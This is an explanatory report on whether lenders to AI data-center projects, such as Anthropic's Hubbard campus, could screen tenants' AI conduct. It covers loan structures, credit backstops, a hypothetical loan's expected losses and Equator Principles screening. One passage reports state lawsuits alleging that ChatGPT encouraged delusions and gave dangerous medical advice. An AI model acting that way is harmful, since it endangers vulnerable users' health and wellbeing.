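# Screening data-center project loans on the conduct of their AI tenants

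## How a data-center loan is repaid and where the AI tenant sits

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. The largest ones, used to train and run AI models, cost billions of dollars each. The company that owns the building borrows much of that money from banks and private credit funds (investment firms that lend directly) and repays it from the rent. Often a single tenant pays all the rent. That tenant may be an AI developer, or a cloud company that rents computing power to one.

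Lenders on projects of this size commonly review the harm a project may do to people and nature around the site, but they seldom ask how the tenant develops and uses AI. One proposal is for lenders to review the tenant's AI practice before lending, attach conditions to the loan, and keep checking while the debt is outstanding. Whether that could work depends first on who has signed a contract with whom.

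### The project company and its loan

The borrower is usually a special purpose vehicle, or project company, which exists for one project only. It owns the building and holds the lease and the power contracts. The developer, which found the site and manages construction, owns shares in the project company but does not itself owe the debt. If the project fails, the lenders can take the building, the contracts and the cash in the project's accounts, but not the developer's other property. Lenders call this limited recourse. The recourse is limited rather than absent because developers often make some promises of their own. At the Lake Mariner campus, for example, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund the completion of the buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finances its computing.

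The project company receives no rent during construction. Under a typical construction loan, the lenders commit the whole sum at the start, and the company draws it in instalments, each after an engineer certifies that the work has reached the agreed stage. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the assets the lenders could seize. Debt for chips can also be staged. Epoch AI describes a separate $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's AI processors, and investors expect to release that money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

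Rent starts when the project company hands over finished space. The tenant signs the lease long before that, because the project company uses the signed lease to secure the loan. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares the tenant to a store chain that signs a 20-year lease before a mall is built so that the developer can borrow against it. At Lake Mariner, the initial term is ten years, with two five-year extension options.

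Once the tenant starts paying rent, the money usually goes into an account that the lenders control, and the loan agreement fixes the order of payment. Running costs come first, then interest and principal on the senior debt, then payments to any junior lenders. The owner gets what remains. Lenders use the debt service cover ratio to judge how easily the project company can pay its debt. The ratio is the cash available to pay the debt in a period, divided by the interest and principal due in that period. At a ratio of 1.0, the company has exactly enough to pay.

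The banks that sign the loan often do not keep it. They may sell parts of it to other lenders, or make a short "bridge" loan that the borrower soon repays by selling bonds. The bank that checks the tenant at the start may therefore have no money in the project a year later. Bond buyers normally pay in full on the day of the sale, so they have no later instalment to hold back if they become worried about the tenant.

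### From the lender to the compute user

Up to three contracts link the lender to the compute user, the company that runs AI workloads in the building. The compute user may not hold a lease. The anchor tenant is the tenant whose rent repays most or all of the debt.

| Contract | Who signs it | What each side gives |
|---|---|---|
| Loan agreement | Lender and project company | Construction money, against interest and principal |
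| Lease | Project company and anchor tenant | Finished space with power, against rent |
| Sublease or cloud contract, if the two differ | Anchor tenant and compute user | Computing capacity, against fees |

A contract generally binds only the parties that sign it, so the loan agreement binds the project company but not its tenant or the compute user. If the compute user trains a model in a way the lender thinks reckless, it breaks no promise to the lender. The lender's remedies are against the project company, which had no part in the training and can act against its tenant only if the lease gives it that right. If a cloud company sits between the project company and the compute user, the cloud company's contract with the user must include the same right. Lenders often sign a direct agreement with the anchor tenant, but mainly to keep the lease in force if the project company fails.

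The anchor tenant pays its rent from the compute user's fees, and the borrower uses that rent to service the loan. A lender can therefore depend for 15 years on a compute user with which it has no contract.

### The Hubbard campus

In Hubbard, a small city about 70 miles south of Dallas, Nexus Data Centers is building a 2,900-acre campus with its own gas-fired power plant. Anthropic is the main tenant. At the end of July 2026, Nexus was in advanced talks to borrow $15 billion from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on CNBC and Reuters reporting, describes the package as a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, which a borrower can draw, repay and draw again. The package does not cover Anthropic's chips. Broadcom, which develops them with Google, supports their financing under a separate arrangement.

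Three weeks later, Eagle Point Credit Management, a private credit firm, announced that a further loan to a Nexus subsidiary had completed the funding for the first phase and that Nexus had taken its final decision to invest, according to w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026). Dina's *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts that loan at about $1.3 billion and the whole package at roughly $16 billion, which is consistent with the earlier figure of $15 billion for the banks alone. Eagle Point's loan is a "HoldCo" loan, which goes to a holding company above the project and ranks behind the senior debt. Eagle Point's announcement is the strongest confirmation of the deal. Most of the other terms come from unnamed sources, and Nexus and Anthropic declined to comment on them.

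Eagle Point had lent to the project before, on different terms. At the end of 2025 it held a loan to a Nexus affiliate at 11 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans, according to Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*. Its original plan, in September 2025, was a loan of about $150 million against the land. The larger financing went smoothly only after Anthropic had won the tenancy and Google had agreed to guarantee the senior debt, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026). The identity of the tenant and its guarantor thus seems to have determined what Nexus could borrow. The lenders clearly cared who the tenant was, at least as a source of rent.

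Octus reported that the borrower was expected to replace the bridge loan with bonds or other loans in the fall of 2026. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) gives October 2027 as the completion date of the first building. On that schedule, the banks would be repaid about a year before Anthropic could use the finished building. The same page lists the project's funds as private and not provided by the tenant, which is the purpose of the structure.

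### Credit backstops

Lenders prefer a tenant with a long record of steady cash flow, which Anthropic lacks even though its revenue has grown very fast. So a stronger company provides a credit backstop, which is a promise to pay the rent or the debt if the tenant does not. At Hubbard that company is Google, which limited its support to the minimum the lenders would accept and expects an equity stake of about 20% in the data center and power project in return.

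Accounts differ on what Google promised. Reuters, as Tolomia reports, described guarantees of four Anthropic leases and of the contracts to buy power from the gas plant. Bloomberg, in Dina's account of the Eagle Point loan, described a guarantee of the senior debt. The Reuters version is more specific, and it fits what Google's parent, Alphabet, has disclosed about its data-center backstops. The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* reports that if a tenant defaults, Google may take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space, and that under certain conditions it may end a backstop by paying a fee. The difference matters to the lenders because a guarantee of rent helps them only when rent is due under the lease, while a guarantee of the debt would pay them whatever happened to the lease.

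Alphabet had signed $48.0 billion of backstops on other companies' data-center leases by 30 September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. Nvidia was in talks in October 2026 to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a site that the cloud company Nscale is preparing for Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reports in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*. Anthropic can withdraw from the site if the funding misses a deadline.

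The debt for Anthropic's chips gives some idea of what a backstop is worth. Broadcom backs a $24 billion portion that pays 5.75% interest, while a $4.5 billion portion without its support pays 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that investors in the unsupported portion are also further back in line for repayment, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points is an upper bound on the value of the support. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year at the outset. The $4.5 billion portion also shows that some investors will take the risk of an AI developer directly in return for a higher interest rate.

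A lender with a sound backstop has less reason to worry about what happens to the tenant. If Anthropic stopped paying at Hubbard, Google could pay in its place and put its own machines in the halls. Google arguably has the most reason to watch Anthropic there, since it would be guarantor and part-owner while also helping to design Anthropic's chips and holding a stake in Anthropic. Google also has a commercial interest in how Anthropic behaves, because it sells to Anthropic and competes with it.

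### Who holds the lease

At Hubbard the AI developer holds the lease, so a condition in the lease applies to it directly. Anthropic began leasing this way on a large scale only recently. In June 2026 it had preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt of US capacity and was seeking Google's support for the rent, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). Global Data Center Hub found in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that by the end of that month the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months before.

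At Lake Mariner, the cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings from TeraWulf's project companies, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google supports Fluidstack's rent. The lenders there know who uses the compute, since *Anthropic invests $50 billion in American AI infrastructure* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's Fluidstack sites as custom built for its own work. But a cloud company with many customers can choose which of them use a building, and change them without telling its landlord unless the lease requires it to. Sometimes the public does not learn even the tenant's name. Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for a Texas site and would say only that the tenant was a "high-investment-grade company" (Bloomberg, *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center*, 2026). Hut 8's lenders would presumably insist on knowing more.

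A large technology company that builds for itself may need no project loan. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of the cash from its operations, and sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the same quarter. The buyers of those notes lent to Alphabet as a whole, so the loan involves no project company and no lease that could include a condition. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a hybrid. A joint venture builds and owns it with $26 billion of debt, and Meta occupies it and gives the lenders a special guarantee, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

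A screen on project loans would therefore most affect AI developers that rent data centers, such as Anthropic, and could miss much of what Google does. This division may change, because Anthropic's prospectus reveals plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### What tenant conduct covers

Tenant conduct means how the anchor tenant or compute user develops, secures, releases and uses AI, and whether it obeys the law in doing so. This would include the tests a developer runs for dangerous abilities while it trains a model, and how it responds to bad results. Security mainly means preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Release and use include the decision to put a model on the market and the limits the company sets on what customers may do with it.

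The tenant's ability to pay is a separate matter, which lenders already study closely. Harm at the site is also separate, so emissions from the Hubbard gas plant belong in the project's environmental review, even though the plant exists to serve the tenant.

A tenant's conduct is awkward for a lender to assess for two reasons. First, a developer may train a model in one building and run it in twenty others, so the lender has to ask about the whole company even though it is lending only to one of the company's landlords. Second, conduct changes much faster than leases expire. Anthropic leases its Broadcom-backed chips for five years, and some of its power and data-center contracts have initial terms of 20 years. What a lender learned at signing would be badly out of date well before the final payment.

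### A hypothetical loan

To see what is at stake when a tenant stops paying or a lender asks for more, suppose a project company has finished its building and owes $8 billion. It repays the debt in equal annual payments, and one anchor tenant pays all the rent.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Loan | $8 billion |
| Term | 15 years |
| Interest rate | 6.5%, fixed |
| Debt service | about $0.85 billion a year |
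| Net rent (after running costs) | $1.15 billion a year |
| Debt service cover ratio | about 1.35 |

The standard formula for a level loan gives a yearly payment of 8 × 0.065 ÷ (1 − 1.065⁻¹⁵) = $0.851 billion. In the first year, $0.52 billion of this is interest and $0.33 billion is principal. Dividing the net rent of $1.15 billion by the yearly payment gives the cover ratio of 1.35. About $0.30 billion a year is left for reserves, any junior lenders and the owner.

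Net rent could fall by 26% before the project company could no longer cover its loan payments. That margin can absorb ordinary problems, such as running costs above plan, but it helps little if the only tenant is lost, because the cover ratio then drops immediately to zero unless somebody else pays or moves in. The debt also shrinks slowly. After five years of full payments, the project company still owes about $6.1 billion.

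The 6.5% rate is in line with the mid-2026 market. Bonds for a Texas site that Amazon had leased for 15 years offered a yield of 6.25% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). For a site leased to CoreWeave, a younger and weaker cloud company, investors wanted 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75% even with Google's support. At 7.75%, the hypothetical loan would cost $0.92 billion a year, and the cover ratio would drop to 1.25.

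## What lenders check now, and why tenant conduct is rarely on the list

The interest rate on a data-center loan depends heavily on who the tenant is, but lenders check much more than that before they sign. Karen Fang, global head of infrastructure and sustainable finance at Bank of America, told Reuters in August 2026 that she looks primarily for "the readiness of the project" and "the credit quality of the project". By readiness she meant permits, approvals and the support of people living nearby. *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (Idaho Business Review, 2026) includes her remarks and lists the technical, environmental, zoning, appraisal and insurance reviews that banks carry out before they lend.

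Banks and developers typically start talks at least a year before construction. "Putting the credit agreement in place is only the beginning," said Kevin Curtin, head of AI infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan. Before each instalment of the loan, the builder must show that the project still meets its covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement to do, not do or report something. So lenders already have a routine for repeated checks, at least until they pay out the last instalment.

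### Tenant credit and the lease

Project lenders rely mainly on the asset's own revenue, as Morgan Lewis' *Project Finance in the Data Center Sector* (2026) notes, so they want to know how likely the tenant is to pay the rent for the whole term. Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on Meta's Hyperion financing, explains in its briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that the tenant's own credit and the guarantee behind the rent set a ceiling on a data-center bond's credit rating. A well-drafted lease can raise the rating toward that ceiling but not above it.

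Clifford Chance compares two bonds from one developer, Hut 8. At River Bend in Louisiana, Fluidstack rents the space on behalf of Anthropic and Google provides the credit backstop, as described in New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center*. At Beacon Point in Texas, a large cloud company with a strong credit rating rents directly. Investors accepted a yield about 0.20 percentage points lower at Beacon Point. The bonds also came to market about six weeks apart and had different protections against construction trouble, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much yield investors will give up for a stronger tenant.

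Lenders look more closely at AI developers than at the big cloud companies. Joseph Luca, who underwrites data-center deals, said at a 2025 industry panel that most people are comfortable with the cloud companies. Luca's team develops a "house view" on whether an AI tenant will be around in five or ten years, according to IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025*. Conduct could affect that view, since a ban or a large lawsuit can put a young company out of business, but Luca mentioned only survival and creditworthiness.

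Lenders then check the lease for ways the tenant could get out of it. Clifford Chance calls a tenant's right to terminate for convenience a "non-starter" for a rated bond. The firm would let a tenant leave early, if at all, only after serious and lasting failures by the landlord or prolonged events outside anyone's control. Even then, the tenant should give up only the affected part of the building and pay a fee sized to the outstanding debt. Rights to shrink the leased space worry lenders for the same reason. *Data Center Leases*, from the rating agency KBRA, points out that rights to transfer the lease to another company do too. For such transfers, Clifford Chance recommends requiring the landlord's consent, tied to a purely financial test of the new tenant, based on its credit rating or net worth.

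Lenders read these clauses more closely when markets fall. *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (Reuters, 2026) reports that after a sharp drop in technology shares in early November 2026, some banks became reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with a backstop from a company such as Google. Lenders were also checking when large technology customers could cut or end their commitments. The bankers and investors Reuters interviewed talked about full loan books, falling share prices and possible new limits on data centers after the midterm elections, but none mentioned how the tenants were developing AI.

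### Power, construction, permits and insurance

Omer Farooq, a lender on the same 2025 panel, ranked "the power story" among the first three things to consider. Leases usually leave the risk of a power shortage with the tenant, but a building without electricity is poor security for a loan. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), another law firm's guide, from Cleary Gottlieb, reports that projects built in 2022 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than three years for those built in 2008.

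The safest lease for a lender is one that starts on a fixed date, whether or not the site is ready. Dhaval Shah, the lead rating analyst on the Hyperion bond, told the panel that Meta's rent begins on 1 June 2029 even if the power has not arrived. Oracle has since tested a similar protection in New Mexico, where it served a force majeure notice on the developer after power for a campus ran late. The notice claimed that events beyond Oracle's control excused or postponed its duties. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, cites people familiar with the $18 billion loan as saying that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came. One banker still expected the notice to lead some banks to seek tighter terms.

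Many leases do not start until the building is finished. If the project company misses the deadline, the tenant may be able to leave, and Cleary Gottlieb warns that the backstop may then never take effect. Lenders therefore check the contractors, the budget for overruns and the completion guarantee, which is the developer's promise to finish the building. They also control when the borrower can spend. CyrusOne, a data-center operator, can use part of a $9.7 billion credit facility for new construction only once it has all the permits and leases, according to a source in the August Reuters report.

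A single campus can hold $20 billion to $30 billion of buildings, chips and backup power, and Farooq said that it is difficult to insure that much for its full replacement value. Project lenders have experience with a lower standard called probable maximum loss, an estimate of the worst damage that one event is likely to do. Farooq's institution also limits how much it lends in any one state and against any one large cloud company.

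ProSight's *What Lenders Need To Underwrite in AI Data Centers*, written for bankers, covers much of the same ground in five points: power and water, regulation and community pressure, the cost of replacing equipment, the sources of revenue, and the operator. The last point includes cybersecurity, which comes closest to tenant conduct. But the operator runs the building, and an AI tenant may secure its models badly even in a building that someone else runs well. Neither ProSight nor the guides by Clifford Chance and Cleary Gottlieb tell lenders to ask how the tenant tests, secures or releases its AI.

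Published checklists are imperfect evidence, because a bank may ask questions in private that no law firm writes down. Lenders have addressed the legal side of conduct in at least one reported case. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip-export rules to a loan for a data-center company owned by Bain. Lenders can see little of what happens inside the machines, even when those machines secure the debt. Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, complains that lenders against AI chips cannot see the chips' actual output, and proposes reporting standards modeled on the energy industry's. Those standards would cover output, so a lender could have excellent figures without learning anything about safety.

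### How community opposition got onto the list

People who live near data centers complain of noise, ugly buildings, higher power bills and heavy water use. These harms fall on outsiders and don't directly reduce the rent, but lenders began to treat them as a credit matter when opponents became able to stop or delay projects.

Several organizations have tried to count the affected projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the group's figures for the next quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports figures from Relae, which counted only projects that stopped altogether. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of public records and financial information.

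| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | 2026, to early October | Canceled | not stated | over $260 billion |

The totals are hard to reconcile, and the lower numbers in the later rows do not prove that opposition is fading. Relae's count of 16 cancellations is up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026), and then only to 843. On any of these counts, a bank could easily spend a year preparing a loan for a campus that never opens.

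Bankers told Reuters in August that they now examine community concerns when they assess project loans, and that they favor states that welcome data centers. One bank source said these concerns are part of the credit risk assessment. New York had already paused environmental permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year, starting on 14 July 2026. Developers may also drop a site before a bank reviews it. QTS, which Blackstone owns, never asked lenders to fund its Digital Gateway project in Virginia, which was abandoned after strong local opposition.

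Opposition that does not stop construction has had less effect. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, object to a $16 billion campus for Oracle, but the project is going ahead with Bank of America among its financial advisers. A senior banker at a foreign lender said investors were becoming comfortable pricing the risk of cancellation. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) finds that the protests have not slowed the biggest bank lenders but have made them rethink how they manage risk.

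Community opposition is the best precedent for adding tenant conduct to lenders' checks, but it is only partly encouraging. Lenders started to consider harm to outsiders once it threatened project schedules, and they consider it only to the extent that it does. If they follow the same pattern, they would start checking tenant conduct when someone who can interrupt the rent objects to it.

### Why lenders have little reason to ask

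Lenders have spent years making the rent independent of what happens to the tenant's business. They prefer triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as a fixed rent. The rent is due whether the tenant trains a model carefully or recklessly, or leaves the machines off. "As a lender, we feel protected," Farooq said of this arrangement on the 2025 panel.

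A credit backstop gives the lender a second layer of protection. At River Bend, Google's backstop covers the lease payments and related costs that the landlord passes on to the tenant, according to King & Spalding, a law firm that worked on the project. The lender therefore has little reason to care why the tenant missed a payment.

Lenders also gain nothing if the tenant does unusually well. In the first year of the hypothetical $8 billion loan, the lender earns $0.52 billion of interest whether the tenant doubles in value or barely survives. A shareholder might push for better safety practice in the hope of making the company more valuable over time, but the lender only needs conduct good enough to keep the rent coming. A lender ought to dislike reckless tenants, since it shares in the losses if their risks go badly but not in the gains if they go well. With fixed rent and a strong guarantor,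 however, few of those losses reach the lender.

Many banks will no longer hold their loans when a slow-building problem comes to light. Construction loans often run for three years with two optional one-year extensions, and at Hubbard the banks plan to refinance as soon as the borrower has drawn the money, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*. A bank that expects to refinance through the bond market has to care what bond buyers will ask. If the buyers asked about tenant conduct, the bank would too, but the rating criteria that Clifford Chance describes don't prompt buyers to ask about it.

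The last reason is that most of the harm would fall on people other than the lender. If a tenant trained a model in the building and criminals used it to break into hospital computers, the hospitals and their patients would suffer, but the project company would still collect its rent. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A lender that turned the tenant away would lose the interest and fees, while the benefit would go to others.

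Public anger over a data center can occasionally hurt the lender. Residents of Franklin County, Missouri, called for a boycott of Bank of Washington over a local data-center dispute, and at least one opponent closed her checking account, according to American Banker's *Missouri bank faces call for boycott over data-center controversy*. A small bank is vulnerable because it depends on deposits from the residents it has angered. A private credit fund has no checking accounts, and losing a few hundred would barely affect a Wall Street bank.

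### The expected loss on the hypothetical loan

To gauge the incentive, take the $8 billion loan again and suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the tenant's misconduct ends the rent. Suppose also that the lender then loses 30% of what it is owed, after finding a new tenant or selling the building. Both percentages are invented for illustration, since nobody has a record of such losses to estimate them from.

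The expected loss is the chance of the event multiplied by the amount lost. In the first year that is 0.01 × 0.30 × $8 billion = $24 million, or 0.30% of the loan. A yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 14% over 15 years. The amount at risk shrinks as the borrower pays down the debt, and the yearly expected losses total roughly $220 million over the life of the loan, before discounting. A bank that sold the loan after three years would bear about $69 million of that.

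If a backstop pays in full in 95% of these cases, the lender's expected loss in the first year falls to $1.2 million, or 0.015% of the loan. The guarantor takes on the other $22.8 million. On these assumptions, the guarantor has 19 times as much reason as the lender to watch the tenant, though a company like Google could recover some of its loss by using the building itself.

For its River Bend project, Hut 8 first sought a bank loan for 85% of the construction cost at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR. It later raised the loan to 90% of the cost and expected to pay 2.40 points, according to New Project Media's *Hut 8 modifies project finance terms for River Bend project*. The lenders wanted 0.15 points more for a somewhat larger loan against the same buildings. Conduct risk without a backstop, at 0.30%, would be twice that, and a careful lender would want to be paid for it. With the backstop,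 the risk would be a tenth as large and could be too small to affect the loan's price.

The result also limits how much a lender would sensibly spend on checking. With the backstop, a screen that removed all risk of misconduct would save the lender at most $1.2 million in the first year. A realistic screen that halved the risk would save $600,000, which might pay for two or three specialists. Without the backstop, halving the risk would save $12 million.

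These sums may be too low, because misconduct affects the whole company. A developer that lost its business would stop paying for all its buildings at about the same time. Its landlords would all be looking for new tenants at once, and the guarantor would face many claims. The table shows the first-year effect of a larger loss and a weaker backstop, keeping the yearly chance at 1%.

| Share of the loan lost | Cases in which the backstop pays | Expected loss | As a share of the loan |
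|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | $24 million | 0.30% |
| 30% | 95% | $1.2 million | 0.015% |
| 60% | none | $48 million | 0.60% |
| 60% | 80% | $9.6 million | 0.12% |

In the last row, the lender's expected loss is eight times as high as with the original backstop. A lender with loans on several buildings for one AI developer should probably use figures like those in that row. It would also need to look at its total exposure to the developer, because loans that each look safe alone could fail together.

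### How conduct could reach the lender

A tenant's misconduct costs the lender money only if it leaves the tenant unable to pay or lets the tenant out of the lease, and the guarantor then fails to cover the shortfall. The most familiar trigger is a lawsuit. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Those claims involved tenant conduct because they concerned how the company obtained material for its work.

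The settlement does not seem to have deterred lenders. At the end of the same month, the banks led by Morgan Stanley were in advanced talks on the $15 billion for Hubbard. The settlement was less than 0.5% of the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started, and Google was backing the rent. The same misconduct could push a smaller tenant into default, since $1.5 billion is about 16 months of net rent on the hypothetical building.

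The state lawsuits against OpenAI concern how the company releases its products, and they are at a much earlier stage. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

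Suits like these can lead to penalties and to court orders that change how a company sells its product. The orders could matter more to a lender, because a fine is paid once while a restriction can reduce revenue for years. There is little sign so far that lenders are worried. The Reuters report on nervous AI lenders came out less than four weeks after the eight states sued and does not mention the suits. The lenders had either judged the risk to be small or not considered it.

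A halt order would be more abrupt. If a court or regulator ordered a tenant to stop training or selling a model, the tenant would still owe rent but might lose the income that paid for it. It might also use Oracle's argument to claim that the order excused it from the lease. A lender could reply that the tenant had brought the order on itself, and a well-written lease would settle the point in advance. The damage would depend on the order's scope. A tenant that had to withdraw one model could use the building for its other models. A ban on training above a certain scale could empty many buildings at once and leave few companies able to take them over.

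Customers can also leave without a court's involvement, for instance after a theft of their data or a series of harmful failures. A large developer with thousands of customers would probably lose them slowly enough for lenders to see the decline in its accounts. The risk is greater where a cloud company holds the lease and sublets the whole building to one compute user. If that user failed or left, the cloud company would lose all its income from the building at once and still owe the rent. Lenders already read such contracts for the customer's rights to reduce or end its commitment, so with little extra work they could check whether misconduct by either side is among the grounds.

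## How environmental and social screening works, and where it stops at the tenant

Lenders commonly review a project's harm to people and nature through environmental and social screening, which leads to conditions in the loan. The best-known framework is the Equator Principles, ten voluntary principles that ten financial institutions launched in 2003. If lenders began to review tenant conduct, this screening would be the obvious place to do it, because member banks already have specialists who study each project and already write the findings into the loan agreement.

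### One campus through the process

In May, Equator Principles (2026) released data-center guidance, written by the engineering firm Arup, that includes a worked example much like the campuses that AI developers rent. In the example, a company is building ten data centers with about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity on undeveloped land in a dry region, beside small communities that nobody has consulted. A technology company will rent the buildings and install and run the machines. For the first three years the power will come from gas plants that a local utility is developing, and after that mostly from a new renewable farm.

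A member bank first checks that the loan is in scope. The Principles apply to project finance when the whole project costs at least $10 million, so project finance for a large data center always qualifies. They apply to a corporate loan only if most of the money goes to one project that the client effectively controls, the loan and the bank's own share of it are each at least $50 million, and the term is at least two years. Alphabet's recent note sales would fall outside the Principles' scope.

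The bank then puts the project in one of three categories, according to how much harm it could do.

| Category | Possible harm | Example in the guidance | Independent consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Significant, perhaps irreversible | 1-gigawatt campus on undeveloped land in a dry region | Required |
| B | Limited, local and mostly reversible | 80-megawatt shared data center on an old industrial site | Where appropriate |
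| C | Minimal or none | 5-megawatt refit inside an existing building | Not required |

Arup advises banks to assume that a data center could do significant harm until the borrower shows otherwise. Its signs of a Category A project include undeveloped land, heavy water use in a dry region, a carbon-intensive grid and new fossil-fuel generation that runs around the clock. The Hubbard campus, with its own gas plant, would probably be in Category A. None of the signs concerns what the tenant does with the computers. A bank would put two campuses that used the same land, power and water in the same category even if one stored hospital records and the other trained the most capable AI models.

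The borrower on a Category A project must carry out a full environmental and social impact assessment. In the worked example, national law does not require one and construction has already begun, so the banks have to request it late, when changes cost more. An independent consultant reviews the borrower's work. The banks and the consultant find risks to water supplies, wildlife habitat and local residents. They also list the borrower's lack of much control over operations, a risk that comes from the lease.

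The next step is an action plan, which sets tasks to close the gaps in the borrower's work. Here the borrower needs a water strategy, proper consultation with the neighbors, a procedure for their complaints, and a plan for coordinating with its power suppliers. The banks also check the lease for operating requirements, performance measures, audit rights and reporting.

The borrower then promises in the loan agreement to comply. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance* notes that lenders must include such covenants and that independent monitoring continues after the loan closes. If the borrower fails to comply, the banks normally give it time to return to compliance before they consider calling a default.

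Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025* gives an idea of how often a member bank screens projects. It lists 70 project finance deals that closed during the year, with 13 in Category A, 41 in Category B and 16 in Category C. Independent consultants reviewed all 13 Category A projects and 30 of the Category B projects. The bank does not report how many projects it turned down or changed, so the figures show only that the reviews take place.

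### The IFC standards and the lighter rule for rich countries

These reviews use eight Performance Standards from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. The standards cover environmental and social risk management, working conditions, pollution and resource use, community health and safety, land acquisition, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples, and cultural heritage. None of them is about software or what people do with it.

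The standards apply automatically only in some countries. According to O'Melveny's *Impending Updates to the Equator Principles Include Significant Changes for Projects*, banks must check that projects in "Non-Designated" countries comply with both the standards and national law. In a Designated Country, a bank starts with national law alone. To be designated, a country must belong to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and appear on the World Bank's high-income list. The banks don't assess its laws themselves. The United States was on the list in March 2026, so a bank reviewing a campus in Texas would start with federal, state and local rules.

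Projects in rich countries used to face even lighter requirements. The current version of the Equator Principles, in effect since October 2020, lets banks apply IFC standards on top of national law (Milbank, *The New Equator Principles*, 2020). Arup urges banks to consider these standards carefully for data centers, because many governments still regulate the buildings under general industrial rules. In the worked example, the country is Designated, but the banks decide that its laws do not address the project's particular risks, so they add the IFC standards on risk management, resource use and community health.

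In 2025 Standard Chartered assigned Category C to 12 of its 29 project finance deals in Designated Countries, compared with 4 of 41 elsewhere. Differences in the kinds of projects may explain much of the gap.

OECD membership and high income are a reasonable, if rough, sign that a country has working environmental law, but a much weaker sign that it has settled rules for AI. A bank that extended its review to tenant conduct would therefore have little reason to review projects less strictly in rich countries, where the largest AI developers rent much of their data-center space.

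### Duties shared with the tenant

On a leased campus, the tenant's machines use most of the electricity, and the tenant decides how many to install and how hard to run them. Much of the environmental damage therefore depends on the tenant. Arup calls this the "operational control" challenge. The borrower remains responsible to the lender for managing the damage, but only within its control and influence.

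Arup therefore suggests that a bank ask which activities the borrower does not control, how much they matter, whether the lease contains environmental and social duties, and whether the borrower can get the tenant to meet international standards. To close the gaps, Arup recommends flow-down, which means passing a duty from the loan agreement into the lease and any sublease so that it binds the tenant. A bank that wanted terms on AI conduct would have to pass them down in the same way.

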